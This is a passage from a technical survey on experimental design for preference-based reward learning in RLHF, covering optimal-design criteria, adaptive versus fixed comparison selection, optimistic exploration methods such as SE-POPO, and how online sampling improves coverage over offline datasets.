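Statisticians studied this problem long before language models. An experimental design is a plan for dividing observations among the possible measurements, and it is locally optimal if it is best only for particular values of the unknown parameters. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, trace local optimality to a 1953 paper by Herman Chernoff. They report that Torsney first investigated optimal designs for the Bradley–Terry model in 2004, and that Graßhoff and Schwabe completely solved the case of three alternatives in 2008. Kahle and colleagues solved the case of four except for one system of inequalities.

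These papers use D-optimality. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which minimises the volume of the joint confidence region for all the parameters. It therefore targets every reward difference, whereas the example with A, B and C concerned only one.

The best design changes as the rewards move. With three responses of equal reward, the D-optimal design gives each of the three pairs a third of the labels. As A and C move apart, with B in between, the pair A–C gets fewer labels and eventually none. From then on, the best design is a chain, with half of the labels on A–B and half on B–C. Kahle and colleagues derive the exact condition for a chain of any length. With three responses, it is

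V(A–C) ≥ V(A–B) + V(B–C),

where V is again the variance per label. If B is exactly midway, the chain becomes optimal once A and C differ by about 2.1, which corresponds to a preference of 89%. For rewards of 0, 1 and 4 the condition clearly holds, since 56.6 is more than 27.2.

The space of possible rewards therefore divides into regions, each with its own type of best design. The best chain depends on which response has the middle reward. When the rewards are 0, 1 and 4, a learner that wrongly assumes C is in the middle, and so compares A with C and C with B, needs about 3.3 times as many labels to make the confidence region equally small. Kahle and colleagues prove that any D-optimal design with the minimum number of distinct pairs must be a chain, and that every possible chain is optimal for some rewards. Ten responses can form about 1.8 million different chains. To choose among them,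 the learner would need to know the ranking, which is much of what the comparisons are meant to determine.

Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*, extend the work to choices among more than two options. They give a fast algorithm that finds the D-optimal design for given parameters, which supports the view that computation isn't the main difficulty. For each of two real datasets, they calculated the best design for the estimated parameters and compared it with the one the original researchers had used. In both cases the original design was less efficient than giving every possible set of options an equal share, and equal shares were measurably less efficient than the optimum. In simulations, they found that equal shares became less efficient, on average, as the true parameters spread out.

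The two datasets are a good example of applying a parameter-dependent criterion to a finished study. Given estimates of the reward parameters, the criterion can show how many observations the study wasted. The people who designed the study did not have those estimates, so they could not have used the criterion to choose comparisons.

### Further obstacles

Even a learner with a good guess at θ* would face other problems in using these bounds to collect data. One is choosing δ, where each bound holds with probability 1 − δ. A very small δ makes the intervals so wide that they can fail to rule out a clearly worse response as the best, while a larger δ leaves a substantial chance that an interval misses the true value.

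The best choice of δ depends on the unknown reward. For pessimistic maximum likelihood, Chen and Tan point out that it is about e^(−n/h), where n is the number of comparisons and h is the problem's difficulty, which depends on the true reward gaps. With 10,000 comparisons, this is about 0.00005 if h is 1,000 but about 0.14 if h is 5,000. If an analyst keeps δ at 0.05, the guarantee allows a 5% chance of a bad choice however large the dataset becomes. Setting δ to 1/√n avoids this and doesn't require knowing h, but the guaranteed loss then falls only at roughly the rate 1/√n. A collection rule that stops comparing a pair when its interval excludes zero also needs a δ chosen without knowing the true reward.

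A learner that uses earlier labels to choose pairs also breaks a condition of the local bound, which can bias the data. For example, two responses, A and B, are equally good. The learner asks one person to compare them, stops if that person prefers A, and otherwise asks a second person. The recorded share for A is 100% half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 0% a quarter of the time. The average is 62.5%, although the true preference is 50%. Every person answered honestly, so the bias comes entirely from the decision about when to ask again.

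More labels don't necessarily fix this. If two responses are tied, a learner that checks the usual 95% confidence interval for their difference after every label, and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, will eventually declare one better. Some confidence bounds account for adaptive choices, but they are usually wider.

Zhao and Jun's method avoids this problem by collecting a second set of labels. It works in rounds and chooses each round's pairs before collecting any of that round's labels. At the end, people label all the pairs from those rounds again, and the method fits the final reward model to the new labels alone. The choice of pairs then can't depend on the labels in the final fit, so the local bound applies. But this doubles the number of labels from the main rounds. Discarding the first set makes the proof work, but it seems hard to justify in practice when each label costs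 money.

A bound is also only an upper limit on the error. The allocation with the lowest bound might not have the lowest error, because the bound may be much looser for some allocations than for others.

Minimising the computable bound can select the wrong comparisons. This bound replaces the curvature of every pair with the smallest value that the assumed reward range allows. All pairs then look equally informative, so comparing A with C directly always appears four times as good as the detour through B. If the true rewards are 0, 5 and 10, the direct comparison has a variance of about 22,000/n and the detour about 600/n. A learner that minimised the bound would choose the direct comparison and need about 37 times as many labels as the detour for the same variance. The bound would still be valid, because it does not guarantee that the direct comparison is the best choice.

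The sharp bound is much better in this respect but still imperfect, because the ideal allocation comes from a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for getting the sign right. Suppose courtesy has a true weight of 1 and humour a true weight of 5, and each pair on the list again differs by one unit of one feature. The ideal allocation gives 54% of the labels to humour, because a weight of 5 is hard to measure precisely when 99% of people agree. But to get the sign right, the learner only needs a majority to favour the funnier email, and a few labels are enough for that. With many labels, the best shares for avoiding a wrong sign are about 94% for courtesy and 6% for humour. The ideal allocation needs about twice as many labels as those shares do to reach the same small chance of a mistake.

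Zhao and Jun prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any reliable method needs. The main term in their own guarantee matches this bound up to constants, logarithms and a factor of 1/(8σ′(B)), where B is the largest true reward difference on the list. The factor is about 19 for B = 5 and about 2,750 for B = 10. Calling the allocation "ideal" is therefore fair when the rewards on the list are close together, but nobody has shown that it is near the best possible when some pairs have very different rewards.

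### What the circle does not rule out

A learner can't calculate the best allocation exactly before it has labels, but it can still guide its choice with an estimate of θ* or a worst case over the possible values of θ*.

A rough estimate of the rewards may be enough to choose the comparisons. In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 4, suppose the learner thinks B's reward is 1.5. It would then put 41% of the labels on A–B instead of 32%, which would raise the variance by only 3%, from 48.4/n to 49.8/n. About 80 comparisons of A with B would estimate their difference with a standard error of 0.25, a small part of the 1,210 labels the whole task requires. Kahle and colleagues similarly suggest that a small screening experiment could show that the plausible parameters all lie in one region, which would make the type of best design clear even if the exact rewards were unknown.

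A cautious choice can also do fairly well without any estimate. If the learner knows that C's reward is 4 higher than A's and that B's reward is either 1 or 3, it can split the labels equally between A–B and B–C. The variance is then 54.4/n for either value of B's reward, about 12% above the variance of the best split.

A learner can also find directions with no data without knowing any rewards. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, study how to learn a person's attitude to risk from choices between lotteries, using the same logistic model. They point out that the data matrix, unlike criteria based on the information matrix, can guide new questions without any estimate of the parameters. If a direction has no data, a new comparison can help with it only if its feature difference lies outside the span of the earlier ones,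 which the learner can check before anyone gives a label. So if nobody has compared emails that differ in humour, the data matrix alone shows that the next comparison should involve humour. The true reward matters for choosing which two emails to compare and how many labels to collect for them.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes a related approach for language models. Uncertainty about a preference depends on the unknown reward gap, so the method replaces the gap with a measure of uncertainty calculated from past comparisons.

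Such substitutes don't always remove the dependence on the true reward completely. Zhao and Jun's method of collecting labels in rounds estimates θ* from an initial batch and updates the estimate in each round. But to size the initial batch, the user has to supply a lower limit on σ′(θ* · z) for the pairs on the list, and that limit is an assumption about the unknown reward.

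## How can comparisons be chosen while the reward is still unknown?

Any method for choosing comparisons needs a substitute for the unknown θ*. Some methods use only the features of the responses, which the learner can compute before collecting labels. Others plan for the worst plausible reward, or for an average over plausible rewards. A learner can also estimate the reward from an early batch of labels and use the estimate to design the next batch. Or it can pick a reward function that fits the labels so far, act as if that function were correct, and revise it using the resulting comparisons.

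### Using only the features

Zhu and colleagues suggest a very simple rule in a remark on online learning: compare the two responses whose feature difference the earlier comparisons cover worst. The learner computes

zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z

for every available pair and asks about the pair with the largest value. In the dataset with 9,900 comparisons on courtesy and 100 on humour, one unit of humour scores about 99 times as high as one unit of courtesy. The learner therefore asks about humour until the two features have had about equal attention. If the available pairs include one that differs in both features, that pair scores slightly higher still.

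Instead of choosing one pair at a time, the learner can work out the whole plan in advance. Write Σ(s) for the data matrix that a given set of shares s would produce. Two criteria are common:

- A D-optimal design maximises a determinant, as before, but here it is the determinant of Σ(s) instead of the information matrix.
- A G-optimal design makes the largest value of zᵀΣ(s)⁻¹z as small as possible, so that no pair has a very uncertain reward difference.

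Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same shares solve both problems, and that under these shares the largest value of zᵀΣ(s)⁻¹z is d, the number of features. For any shares, the average of zᵀΣ(s)⁻¹z over the planned comparisons is d, so the largest value is at least d. The same quantity is the rate at which the logarithm of the determinant rises when z gets a larger share. If a pair had a rate above the average under D-optimal shares, moving comparisons to that pair would increase the determinant, which these shares already maximize. So no pair has a value above d.

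When three responses A, B and C share no features, d is 2 because only their differences matter. If the learner gives each pair a third of the comparisons, every pair has a value of 2, which equals d, so this design is optimal. If the learner instead splits the comparisons evenly between A–B and B–C, the value for A–C rises to 4 and the determinant falls by a quarter.

The rule of Zhu and colleagues applies the same idea one comparison at a time. Adding a comparison z to an unnormalised data matrix V multiplies its determinant by 1 + zᵀV⁻¹z, so the pair with the largest uncertainty also increases the determinant most.

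*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem from pairs to lists of K answers that a person ranks. Its method, Dope, computes a D-optimal design over the available questions, draws questions at random in the design's proportions, and fits the reward by maximum likelihood. For pairs, the squared error in the worst-estimated reward difference is at most of order (d² + d log(1/δ))/n.

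Choosing questions at random can be far worse than using the optimal design. Suppose that 1,999 of 2,000 email pairs differ only in courtesy and one differs only in humour. Random choice tests humour in one comparison out of 2,000, while the optimal design tests it in half of them, so the standard error for humour is about 32 times as large under random choice.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on questions and answers from two real datasets. They fitted a reward model to the rankings or choices recorded in each dataset, then simulated rankings from that model. On 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, with five answers each, the best competing method needed 500 rankings to order the answers as well as Dope did with 150. On 2,000 questions from an Anthropic dataset, with two answers each, it needed 1,000 to match Dope's 300. These reductions are large, but the simulated rankings follow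 the assumed choice model exactly, and real people's rankings may not.

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, use a similar design to select T pairs from a large pool. They measure loss on the worst prompt, as the reward of the best response minus that of the response chosen. With d features, their upper bound is of order d/√T, apart from a logarithm, and they prove that no method can do better than order d/√T in the worst case. But the upper bound has a constant of about 30 and the lower bound has one of about 0.0017, so they differ by a factor of about 18,000 even before the logarithm. With 16 features, the upper bound guarantees an expected loss below 0.1 only after more than 550 million comparisons. The theorem therefore supports the method's rate of improvement but is little help in deciding how many comparisons to collect.

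The learner must also see the whole pool before choosing. Scheid and colleagues prove that if prompts arrive one at a time and an adversary chooses them, no method can guarantee that the worst-prompt loss goes to zero. For example, the adversary could offer only pairs that differ in courtesy until the last prompt, then offer one that differs in humour, and a single label on humour is not enough to choose well.

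These designs are practical because the learner can send all the pairs to labellers at once. With d features, some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct pairs, or 55 for ten features, however large the pool is. Using so few pairs is efficient if the reward is linear in the features, but repeatedly asking the same questions seems risky if it isn't.

The main drawback of a feature-only design is that it treats a label on a lopsided pair as just as informative as one on a near-tie. The information per label can be as high as 1/4 or as low as the worst-case curvature γ, the logistic derivative at the largest possible reward difference. A G-optimal design may therefore need up to 1/(4γ) times as many labels as the best design for the true reward to bring the variance of the worst-estimated pair down to a given level. This factor is at most 2.4 if reward differences never exceed 2, but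 it can reach 38 if they can be as large as 5, and 5,500 if they can be as large as 10.

Both papers assume that the features and the reward parameters have length at most 1. This limits reward differences to 2, which keeps the factor small but also means that no response can be preferred over another more than 88% of the time. Language models often produce pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, so the assumption removes much of the difficulty.

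### Planning for the worst case or for an average

To account for the curvature, a learner can choose the shares whose worst result across all plausible values of θ* is best. This differs from assuming the lowest curvature for every pair, because only some pairs are lopsided under any single value of θ*.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, C's reward is known to be about 4 higher than A's, and the learner wants to estimate that difference more precisely. If A's reward is set to 0 and B's could be anywhere from 0 to 4, the plan with the lowest worst-case variance is to compare A with C every time, which gives a variance of 56.6/n wherever B lies. Splitting the labels equally between A–B and B–C could give a variance as high as 121/n. But if the learner knows that B's reward is between 1 and 3, the equal split is better, with a variance of at most 54.4/n.

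Planning for an average requires a prior, a probability distribution over θ* that the learner adopts before seeing any labels. If every reward for B between 1 and 3 is equally likely, the equal split has an average variance of 43.4/n, compared with 56.6/n for direct comparison. If every reward between 0 and 4 is equally likely, the equal split's average rises to 62.6/n and direct comparison is better. So under either approach, the choice of comparisons depends heavily on what the learner assumes about B.

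In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) use a prior to learn one person's taste in images. Their method, ED-PBRL, generates K prompts for an image model, shows the person the K images, and records which one they like best. The information in each choice depends on the probability that the person picks each image, which is unknown. ED-PBRL replaces each probability with 1/K, roughly its average under a prior that favours no image.

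This makes the design problem convex and easy to solve, but it averages the choice probability p when it should average the information. With two images, the information in a choice is proportional to p(1 − p), and the average of p(1 − p) is less than 1/4 even when the average of p is 1/2. If the reward difference has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, for example, the average is about 0.115. The shortfall is greatest for pairs with large feature differences, since those are the most likely to have p near 0 or 1. Setting p to 1/2 for every pair ignores this shortfall and turns the information matrix into the data matrix divided by four, so with two options the prior-based design depends only on the features.

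Schacht and colleagues prove that the estimate's error is at most a constant times the inverse of the true information matrix, and their algorithm finds the best design for the approximate matrix. However, a design with a large approximate matrix is not guaranteed to have a large true one.

In the main test, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the user and chose which of four images best matched a style such as "noir" or "watercolor". With the strongest regularisation tested, the fitted reward predicted about 60% of GPT-4.1-mini's later choices, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy stayed near that level with less training data but fell with random training questions.

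A fully Bayesian learner updates the prior after every answer and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. This is the uncertainty about the next answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if θ* were known. Suppose one unit of humour is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2. If two emails differ by one unit of humour, the learner cannot predict which one people will prefer, so the label has one bit of uncertainty. If the learner knew the weight, it could predict the label 88% of the time, leaving 0.53 bits. The expected gain is therefore 0.47 bits. The label for two nearly identical emails also has one bit of uncertainty, but knowing θ* would not reduce it, so the expected gain is zero and the learner avoids asking about them.

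Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, apply this criterion to questionnaires in which people choose from several products. A question with many options can be more informative but is more likely to go unanswered, so they multiply the expected gain by the estimated chance of an answer. To limit computation, they represent the distribution over preferences by sampled values, called particles, and search only some of the possible questions. They tested the method only in simulations.

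A Bayesian learner can use earlier answers to choose later questions. If the prior and the choice model are right, the posterior distribution is correct however the questions were chosen. The confidence bounds in the earlier sections are not guaranteed to hold when questions depend on earlier answers. However, the Bayesian result depends on a good prior. A prior that wrongly assigns almost no probability to a liking for humour could keep the learner from ever asking about it.

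### Estimating first and then designing

A learner can estimate θ* from some initial labels instead of relying on a prior, then put the estimate into the formula for the ideal allocation. Zhao and Jun do this to predict which response people prefer in each pair on a fixed list. Their method has five steps.

1. **Warm-up.** Collect labels according to a G-optimal design, which needs only the features, and fit a first estimate θ̂.
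2. **Design.** Set a target error ε, starting at 1. Using θ̂ in the information matrix, choose the shares that bring every undecided pair within the target with the fewest labels. The shares must also keep the local error bound valid for the whole list.
3. **Labels.** Collect the planned labels and fit a new θ̂ to this round's labels alone. With high probability, the estimated reward difference for every undecided pair is now within ε of the truth.
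4. **Removal.** Remove each pair whose estimated difference is larger than ε in either direction, since its sign is now clear. Halve ε and return to step 2, until no pairs remain.
5. **Final fit.** Have people label all the pairs from steps 2 to 4 again, and fit the final reward model to the new labels only.

The learner doesn't need to know the true gaps in advance, because it can separate large gaps from small ones by lowering the target ε over successive rounds. A pair with a gap of 1 leaves the list by the third round, when ε is 0.25, and a pair with a gap of 0.1 leaves by the sixth. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of labels needed per pair, so most of the labels go to near-ties.

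A rough estimate of θ* is enough for step 2 because the information in a label changes slowly with the reward difference. The logarithm of σ′(t) never changes faster than t, so if an estimated reward difference is within 1 of the truth, the estimated information is within a factor of e (about 2.7) of its true value. Zhao and Jun use a lemma from Jun and colleagues stating that, with high probability, the whole estimated information matrix is within a factor of 3 of the true one for every possible choice of shares.

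Shares chosen from the estimate therefore need at most nine times as many labels as the ideal shares for the same variance, because the estimated information can be off by up to a factor of 3 for the chosen shares and another factor of 3 for the alternatives. The overall factor approaches 1 as θ̂ improves. Finding the sign of a reward gap of 0.1 takes about 100 times as many labels as estimating a reward difference to within 1, so for close pairs the estimate needed for the design should take far fewer labels than the task itself.

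The guarantee, however, requires a much larger warm-up than this reasoning suggests. The user has to supply a lower bound on the true curvature. The number of warm-up labels is inversely proportional to this bound, and the constants are large. For a single pair with a true reward difference of 1 and an accepted failure probability of 5%, the formula requires about 27,500 labels even if the user knows the curvature exactly. For 100 pairs with ten features, it requires about 3.2 million if the user can rule out reward differences above 1, and 95 million if the user allows differences of up to 5.

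Zhao and Jun give a lower bound on the number of labels any reliable method needs to distinguish θ* from every alternative that would reverse a preference on the list. They measure the evidence in a label by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distributions under θ* and under the alternative. For a single pair with a reward difference of 1, the closest alternative is a tie, and the lower bound is about 19 labels. For a difference of 0.1, it is about 1,700. Unless the list contains very small differences, the bound is far below the number of labels in the warm-up, which would therefore account for most of the labels collected.

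#### The greedy variant

Zhao and Jun also give a simpler rule that needs no lower limit on the curvature. After each label or batch, the learner computes a confidence interval for every pair and asks about the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − size of the estimated reward difference.

Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 2.0 ± 1.5 and another has 0.1 ± 0.4. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the sign is already clear and the score is −0.5. The second pair scores 0.3, so the learner selects it for comparison. Choosing by width alone would select the first pair. Uncertainty sampling, which considers only how close a pair is to a tie, would also select the second pair, but it would keep selecting a near-tie that people had already compared thousands of times.

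There is little theory for the greedy rule. Zhao and Jun analyse it only for the example in which each pair differs in exactly one feature, and no two pairs differ in the same one. Their analysis also uses a confidence bound that requires the choice of pairs not to depend on the labels, but under the greedy rule it does.

#### How the methods did in experiments

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They computed features with a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, requested labels in batches of 50, and repeated the experiment 50 times. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five competing methods, including random choice, D-optimal design and uncertainty sampling. D-optimal design did well early and then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly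 caught up. These results fit the form of the greedy score, which has both a width term similar to D-optimal design's and a gap term similar to uncertainty sampling's.

They then used the fitted rewards to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and evaluated the choices with two larger reward models. The greedy rule scored higher on average than every competing method, under both models and at all three label budgets. Its advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero.

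Zhao and Jun tested the five-step method with simulated labels on 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs had true gaps of 0.61 to 1.00, and forty had gaps of about 0.045 to 0.09. With both about 10,000 and 20,000 labels, the method determined the sign of the gap for more pairs than any competitor, by a confidence criterion that Zhao and Jun chose for the test. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest. The close pairs all differed along nearly the same direction, so it used its labels on those pairs, which provided little information about the other features.

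The tested version differs from the one in the theorem. It used 75 warm-up labels instead of millions, lowered the target more gradually, and fitted the reward to all the labels collected so far instead of discarding some. The good results are therefore evidence for the idea of repeated redesign, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the version that produced them.

Schacht and colleagues also describe a plug-in version of ED-PBRL, which starts with equal choice probabilities, collects a batch of preferences, and uses the resulting estimate to design the next batch. Mukherjee and colleagues compared Dope with a more adaptive design and found that the added adaptivity didn't help for pairs. That may be because the rewards in their tests were close together. If reward differences stay below 2, the information per label varies by at most a factor of 2.4, so using an estimate of θ* can improve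 the design only a little. Zhao and Jun's method also uses the estimate to stop asking about pairs whose reward difference has a clear sign, which can help even when every label is equally informative.

### Acting on plausible rewards

The methods so far aim to estimate the reward accurately across a set of pairs. Much of that accuracy is unnecessary for finding a good policy, which doesn't require knowing exactly how bad the poor responses are. Optimistic methods concentrate on responses that might be the best.

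An optimistic learner keeps every reward function that fits the labels reasonably well, finds the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them, and collects comparisons on that policy's responses. If nobody has compared funny emails with other emails, some plausible reward function rates the funny ones highly, so the learner tries a funny email. It either finds a response people like or gets labels that rule out that reward function.

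The proof mirrors the one for pessimism. Write J(π) for a policy's true average reward and U(π) for its highest plausible value. If the true reward function is among the plausible ones, and π̂ is the policy with the highest U, then

J(π*) ≤ U(π*) ≤ U(π̂), and so J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ U(π̂) − J(π̂).

The loss is at most the uncertainty about π̂, the policy that the learner chose, whereas under pessimism it depended on the uncertainty about the best policy. An offline learner can't reduce the uncertainty about π̂ if its data don't cover that policy, but an online learner can, because it collects its next labels on π̂'s responses. So if the loss is large, the new labels are informative.

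Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, replaces the most favourable reward with a random one. The learner draws θ from its current posterior distribution and finds the best response under that draw. It can then draw again and compare the two responses. Suppose that a courteous email has a reward of 1.0 ± 0.1 and a funny one a reward of 0 ± 1, where the second number is the standard deviation of a normal distribution. The funny email has the higher reward in about 16% of draws, so about 27% of pairs of draws lead to a comparison between the two emails. As the estimates improve, the funny email is chosen less often unless it really is better. This method avoids searching for the most favourable reward function but requires sampling from a posterior, and for a neural network both can only be done approximately.

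#### Removing the exponential dependence on the reward range

Optimism alone doesn't solve the problem of lopsided labels. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, every earlier guarantee for online RLHF required a number of comparisons that grew exponentially with the reward range, and some researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable. The paper disproves this conjecture with a method called SE-POPO.

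Part of the problem is the choice of opponent. Several earlier methods compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference model, which is often much worse. Suppose the reference response has a reward of 0 and two candidates have rewards of 6 and 7. The candidates beat the reference 99.75% and 99.91% of the time, so the labels barely distinguish them. Against an opponent with a reward of 6, they would win 50% and 73% of the time. By the standard-error formula, it takes about 560 times as many labels to find the better candidate by comparing each with the reference as by comparing them with each other.

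SE-POPO makes two changes:

- **A better opponent.** The method works in intervals. Within an interval, a fixed policy supplies the second response in every pair. At the end, the newly trained policy becomes the opponent for the next interval.
- **Optimism about winning.** Earlier methods favour reward functions under which the policy would earn a high reward. SE-POPO favours those under which the policy would often beat the current opponent. A win probability can't exceed 1, so a response gains almost nothing from a claim that it is spectacularly good instead of merely good.

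The key lemma concerns any response whose true reward is at most 1 higher than the opponent's. For such a response,

reward lost relative to the best response ≤ 20R × win probability lost relative to the best response,

where R is the reward range and both win probabilities are against the same opponent. If the best response is far better than the opponent, it wins nearly always, while the response in question wins at most 73% of the time, and labels reveal that difference quickly. If the best response is close to the opponent, the logistic curve is steep there and a small reward difference also shows up clearly. The factor in front is therefore proportional to R instead of exponential in it.

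The lemma no longer applies once the policy's reward exceeds its opponent's by more than 1, so SE-POPO keeps replacing the opponent, and the opponent's reward rises along with the policy's. As a result, the number of comparisons grows polynomially with R.

The method is also fairly easy to implement. As in DPO, the policy's own probabilities represent the reward, so the exploration bonus is one extra term in the DPO loss. Many earlier optimistic methods required solving intractable optimisation problems, and experiments with them used simplified versions that the theory didn't cover.

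SE-POPO learns a good policy but not a general-purpose reward model, since the rewards of poor responses may remain very uncertain. It also needs people to label new responses throughout training, while a design that uses only features needs one round of labeling.

#### When ordinary sampling explores enough

A learner may not need optimism if its objective strongly penalizes leaving the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy random, so it keeps producing varied responses. Wu and colleagues proved that acting on the plain estimate is then enough, and pointed out that this avoids the computationally intensive step of calculating optimistic bonuses. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) strengthens their online result.

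*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) bounds the regret, the total loss over T rounds of collecting labels, by a constant times

η · e^(2η) · log T · log(N·T/δ),

where N measures the number of candidate reward functions and η is one over the strength of the penalty. The earlier bound also contained the eluder dimension, which roughly measures how many comparisons in a row can each reveal something that the previous ones did not. For complicated reward functions it can be very large, so removing it is a real improvement.

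The same paper analyses an optimistic rule and finds the same dependence on η, so these bounds show no advantage for optimism. Both bounds grow exponentially with η, as the offline bound does, so neither rule has a useful guarantee when the penalty is weak.

The table compares what the methods require and what their guarantees depend on.

| Method | What the user must supply beforehand | When the learner recomputes its choices | What the guarantee depends on |
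|---|---|---|---|
| Largest uncertainty under the data matrix | Features of the available responses | After each comparison, without waiting for its label | Number of features and worst-case curvature |
| D- or G-optimal design (Mukherjee and colleagues; Scheid and colleagues) | Features of the whole pool | Never | Number of features and worst-case curvature |
| Worst-case design | A set of plausible rewards | Never, unless labels shrink the set | Whether the set contains θ* |
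| Equal choice probabilities (Schacht and colleagues) | Features, and a prior that favours no option | Never in the main version; after each batch in the adaptive one | True information matrix, which the design only approximates |
| Expected information gain (Fukuda and Inoue) | A prior | After each answer | The prior |
| Repeated redesign (Zhao and Jun) | A lower limit on the true curvature | Once per round | True gaps and true information matrix, plus a warm-up that grows as the curvature limit falls |
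| Greedy rule (Zhao and Jun) | An accepted failure probability | After each label or batch | Analysed for one example only |
| Posterior sampling | A prior | After each label or batch | Usually an average over the prior |
| Earlier optimistic methods | A class of reward functions that contains the true one | After each label or batch | Exponential in the reward range |
| SE-POPO | A class of reward functions that contains the true one | Policy at each iteration, opponent once per interval | Polynomial in the reward range |
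| Plain estimate with a penalty | A class of reward functions and the penalty strength | After each label or batch | Exponential in η, logarithmic in the number of rounds |

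## How much do new comparisons repair a poor offline dataset?

People can only compare responses that already exist, and in most online training the current language model writes them. This limits every learner, however well it chooses which responses to compare. In 2025, Xie and colleagues and Foster and colleagues each proved that, in the worst case, a learner that gets its responses from a base model needs about as many samples as the best policy's coverage coefficient, even if it learns online. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, their argument uses two possible responses, the better of which is so rare that the learner is unlikely to see it even once.

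Suppose there are two possible responses, the better one has a reward 1 higher than the other, and the base model writes it once in 22,000 tries. If the penalty for moving away from the base model has strength β = 0.1, the best policy under that penalty writes the better response half the time, or 11,000 times as often as the base model. Each new comparison contains two responses from the base model, so the better one first appears after about 11,000 comparisons on average. Until then, every comparison is between the worse response and itself. With β = 0.05, the best policy can write the better response half the time even if the base model writes it only once in 485 million tries.

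A learner can avoid this wait if another source, such as a person or another model, supplies the response. It may also be able to infer the reward of a response it has never seen from features shared with responses it has seen. Otherwise the wait is the same online and offline, and the two differ afterwards in how fast the error falls.

### Later batches can be more informative

Suppose a base model answers a prompt with a courteous email 1% of the time and a plain one otherwise. People prefer the courteous email 61% of the time, which implies a reward difference of 0.46. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalty writes each email half the time. If the base model writes both responses in every comparison, only 2% of comparisons pair a courteous email with a plain one, and the rest provide no information. If the best policy writes them instead, half of the comparisons include both kinds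 of email, so the average comparison provides about 25 times as much information.

A learner needs about 10,500 useful labels to estimate the best policy's log-odds of writing the courteous email with a standard error of 0.2. An offline learner, which has only the base model's responses, needs about 530,000 comparisons to get that many.

An online learner can start with 21,000 comparisons, of which about 420 are useful, and get a rough estimate with a standard error of 1. If the estimate is wrong by that much, the updated policy writes the courteous email 27% or 73% of the time, depending on the direction of the error, and 39% of its comparisons are useful. The learner then needs about 27,000 more comparisons, or 48,000 in total. For ten times the precision, the offline learner needs 53 million comparisons, while the online learner needs about 2.2 million if it adds a third round.

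*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives a general version of this argument for linear softmax policies. Such a policy multiplies the base model's probability of each response by e^(θ · φ) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here θ is a vector of reward parameters divided by β, and R is the assumed limit on its length. The coverage coefficient is the smallest number C such that, in every direction, the variance of the features under the best policy is at most C times their variance under the policy that supplies the responses. In the email example it is about 25. C(r) is the largest coefficient of any policy within distance r of the best one. C(0) is 1, and C(r) is at most e^(2r).

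To estimate the best policy's parameters to within ε, an offline learner needs at least a constant times

C(R) / ε²

comparisons in the worst case. The proof uses one prompt and a set of responses that each have their own parameter. The base model rarely writes most of them, although the best policy writes all of them about equally often. There are many such policies, and the labels can tell them apart only when the rare responses turn up. The bound applies to every way of fitting the data, including a separate reward model. If another model wrote the recorded responses, that model's coverage takes the place of the base model's.

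The online learner runs DPO in rounds. In each round the current policy writes both responses, people label them, and the learner fits a new policy to that round's labels alone. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, the total number of comparisons is at most the larger of

R² / ε² and C(R) · ln(R / ε).

Coverage therefore multiplies 1/ε² offline but only a logarithm online. The paper calls this an exponential separation, which is fair for the factor that multiplies coverage. However, the online learner still needs the usual 1/ε² comparisons for precision, so the total number doesn't fall exponentially.

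The logarithm comes from the number of rounds. If the current policy is at distance r from the best one, a batch of n comparisons brings the next policy to a distance of at most

√(c · C(r) / n),

where c depends on the number of features, the reward range and the accepted failure probability. Suppose that C(r) = e^(2r), that n is 400 times c, and that the base model starts at a distance of 3. The guaranteed distances after each round are then 1.0, 0.14, 0.057 and 0.053. Each policy covers the best one better than the last did, so the same number of labels gives a smaller error. Progress stops once coverage is nearly perfect and the batch size limits the precision. With batches a tenth as large, the first bound would be 3.2, and the guarantee would show no progress at all.

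The first and last rounds need the most labels, because coverage is poor at the start and the target is precise at the end. If coverage worsens fast enough with distance, the learner can make the middle batches so small that the total is about the size of the first and last batches combined.

### Adding a design computed in advance

The same paper also has a method that needs only two rounds. Half of the comparisons in each round use responses from the current policy. The other half come from a G-optimal design, adapted to comparisons, that the learner computes before training. With d features, the number of comparisons needed is at most of order

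d · R² / ε²,

apart from logarithms, and C(R) has disappeared.

The designed half makes the first estimate reasonably accurate for every feature difference, so the second policy covers the best policy well. In the second round, the second policy's own responses make the estimate more precise where it matters for the best policy. Xiong and colleagues' earlier method, described below, also removes the dependence on coverage, but it takes about d rounds and recomputes its exploration policy after each.

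This doesn't contradict the limit on sampling from a base model, because half of the responses no longer depend on what the model tends to write. But the learner must be able to produce any response the design selects. The method solves a separate design problem for each prompt, over all possible responses, and nobody can list all possible emails. In practice a developer would have to solve it over a pool of candidates, and if a model wrote the pool, it would probably lack responses that the model almost never writes.

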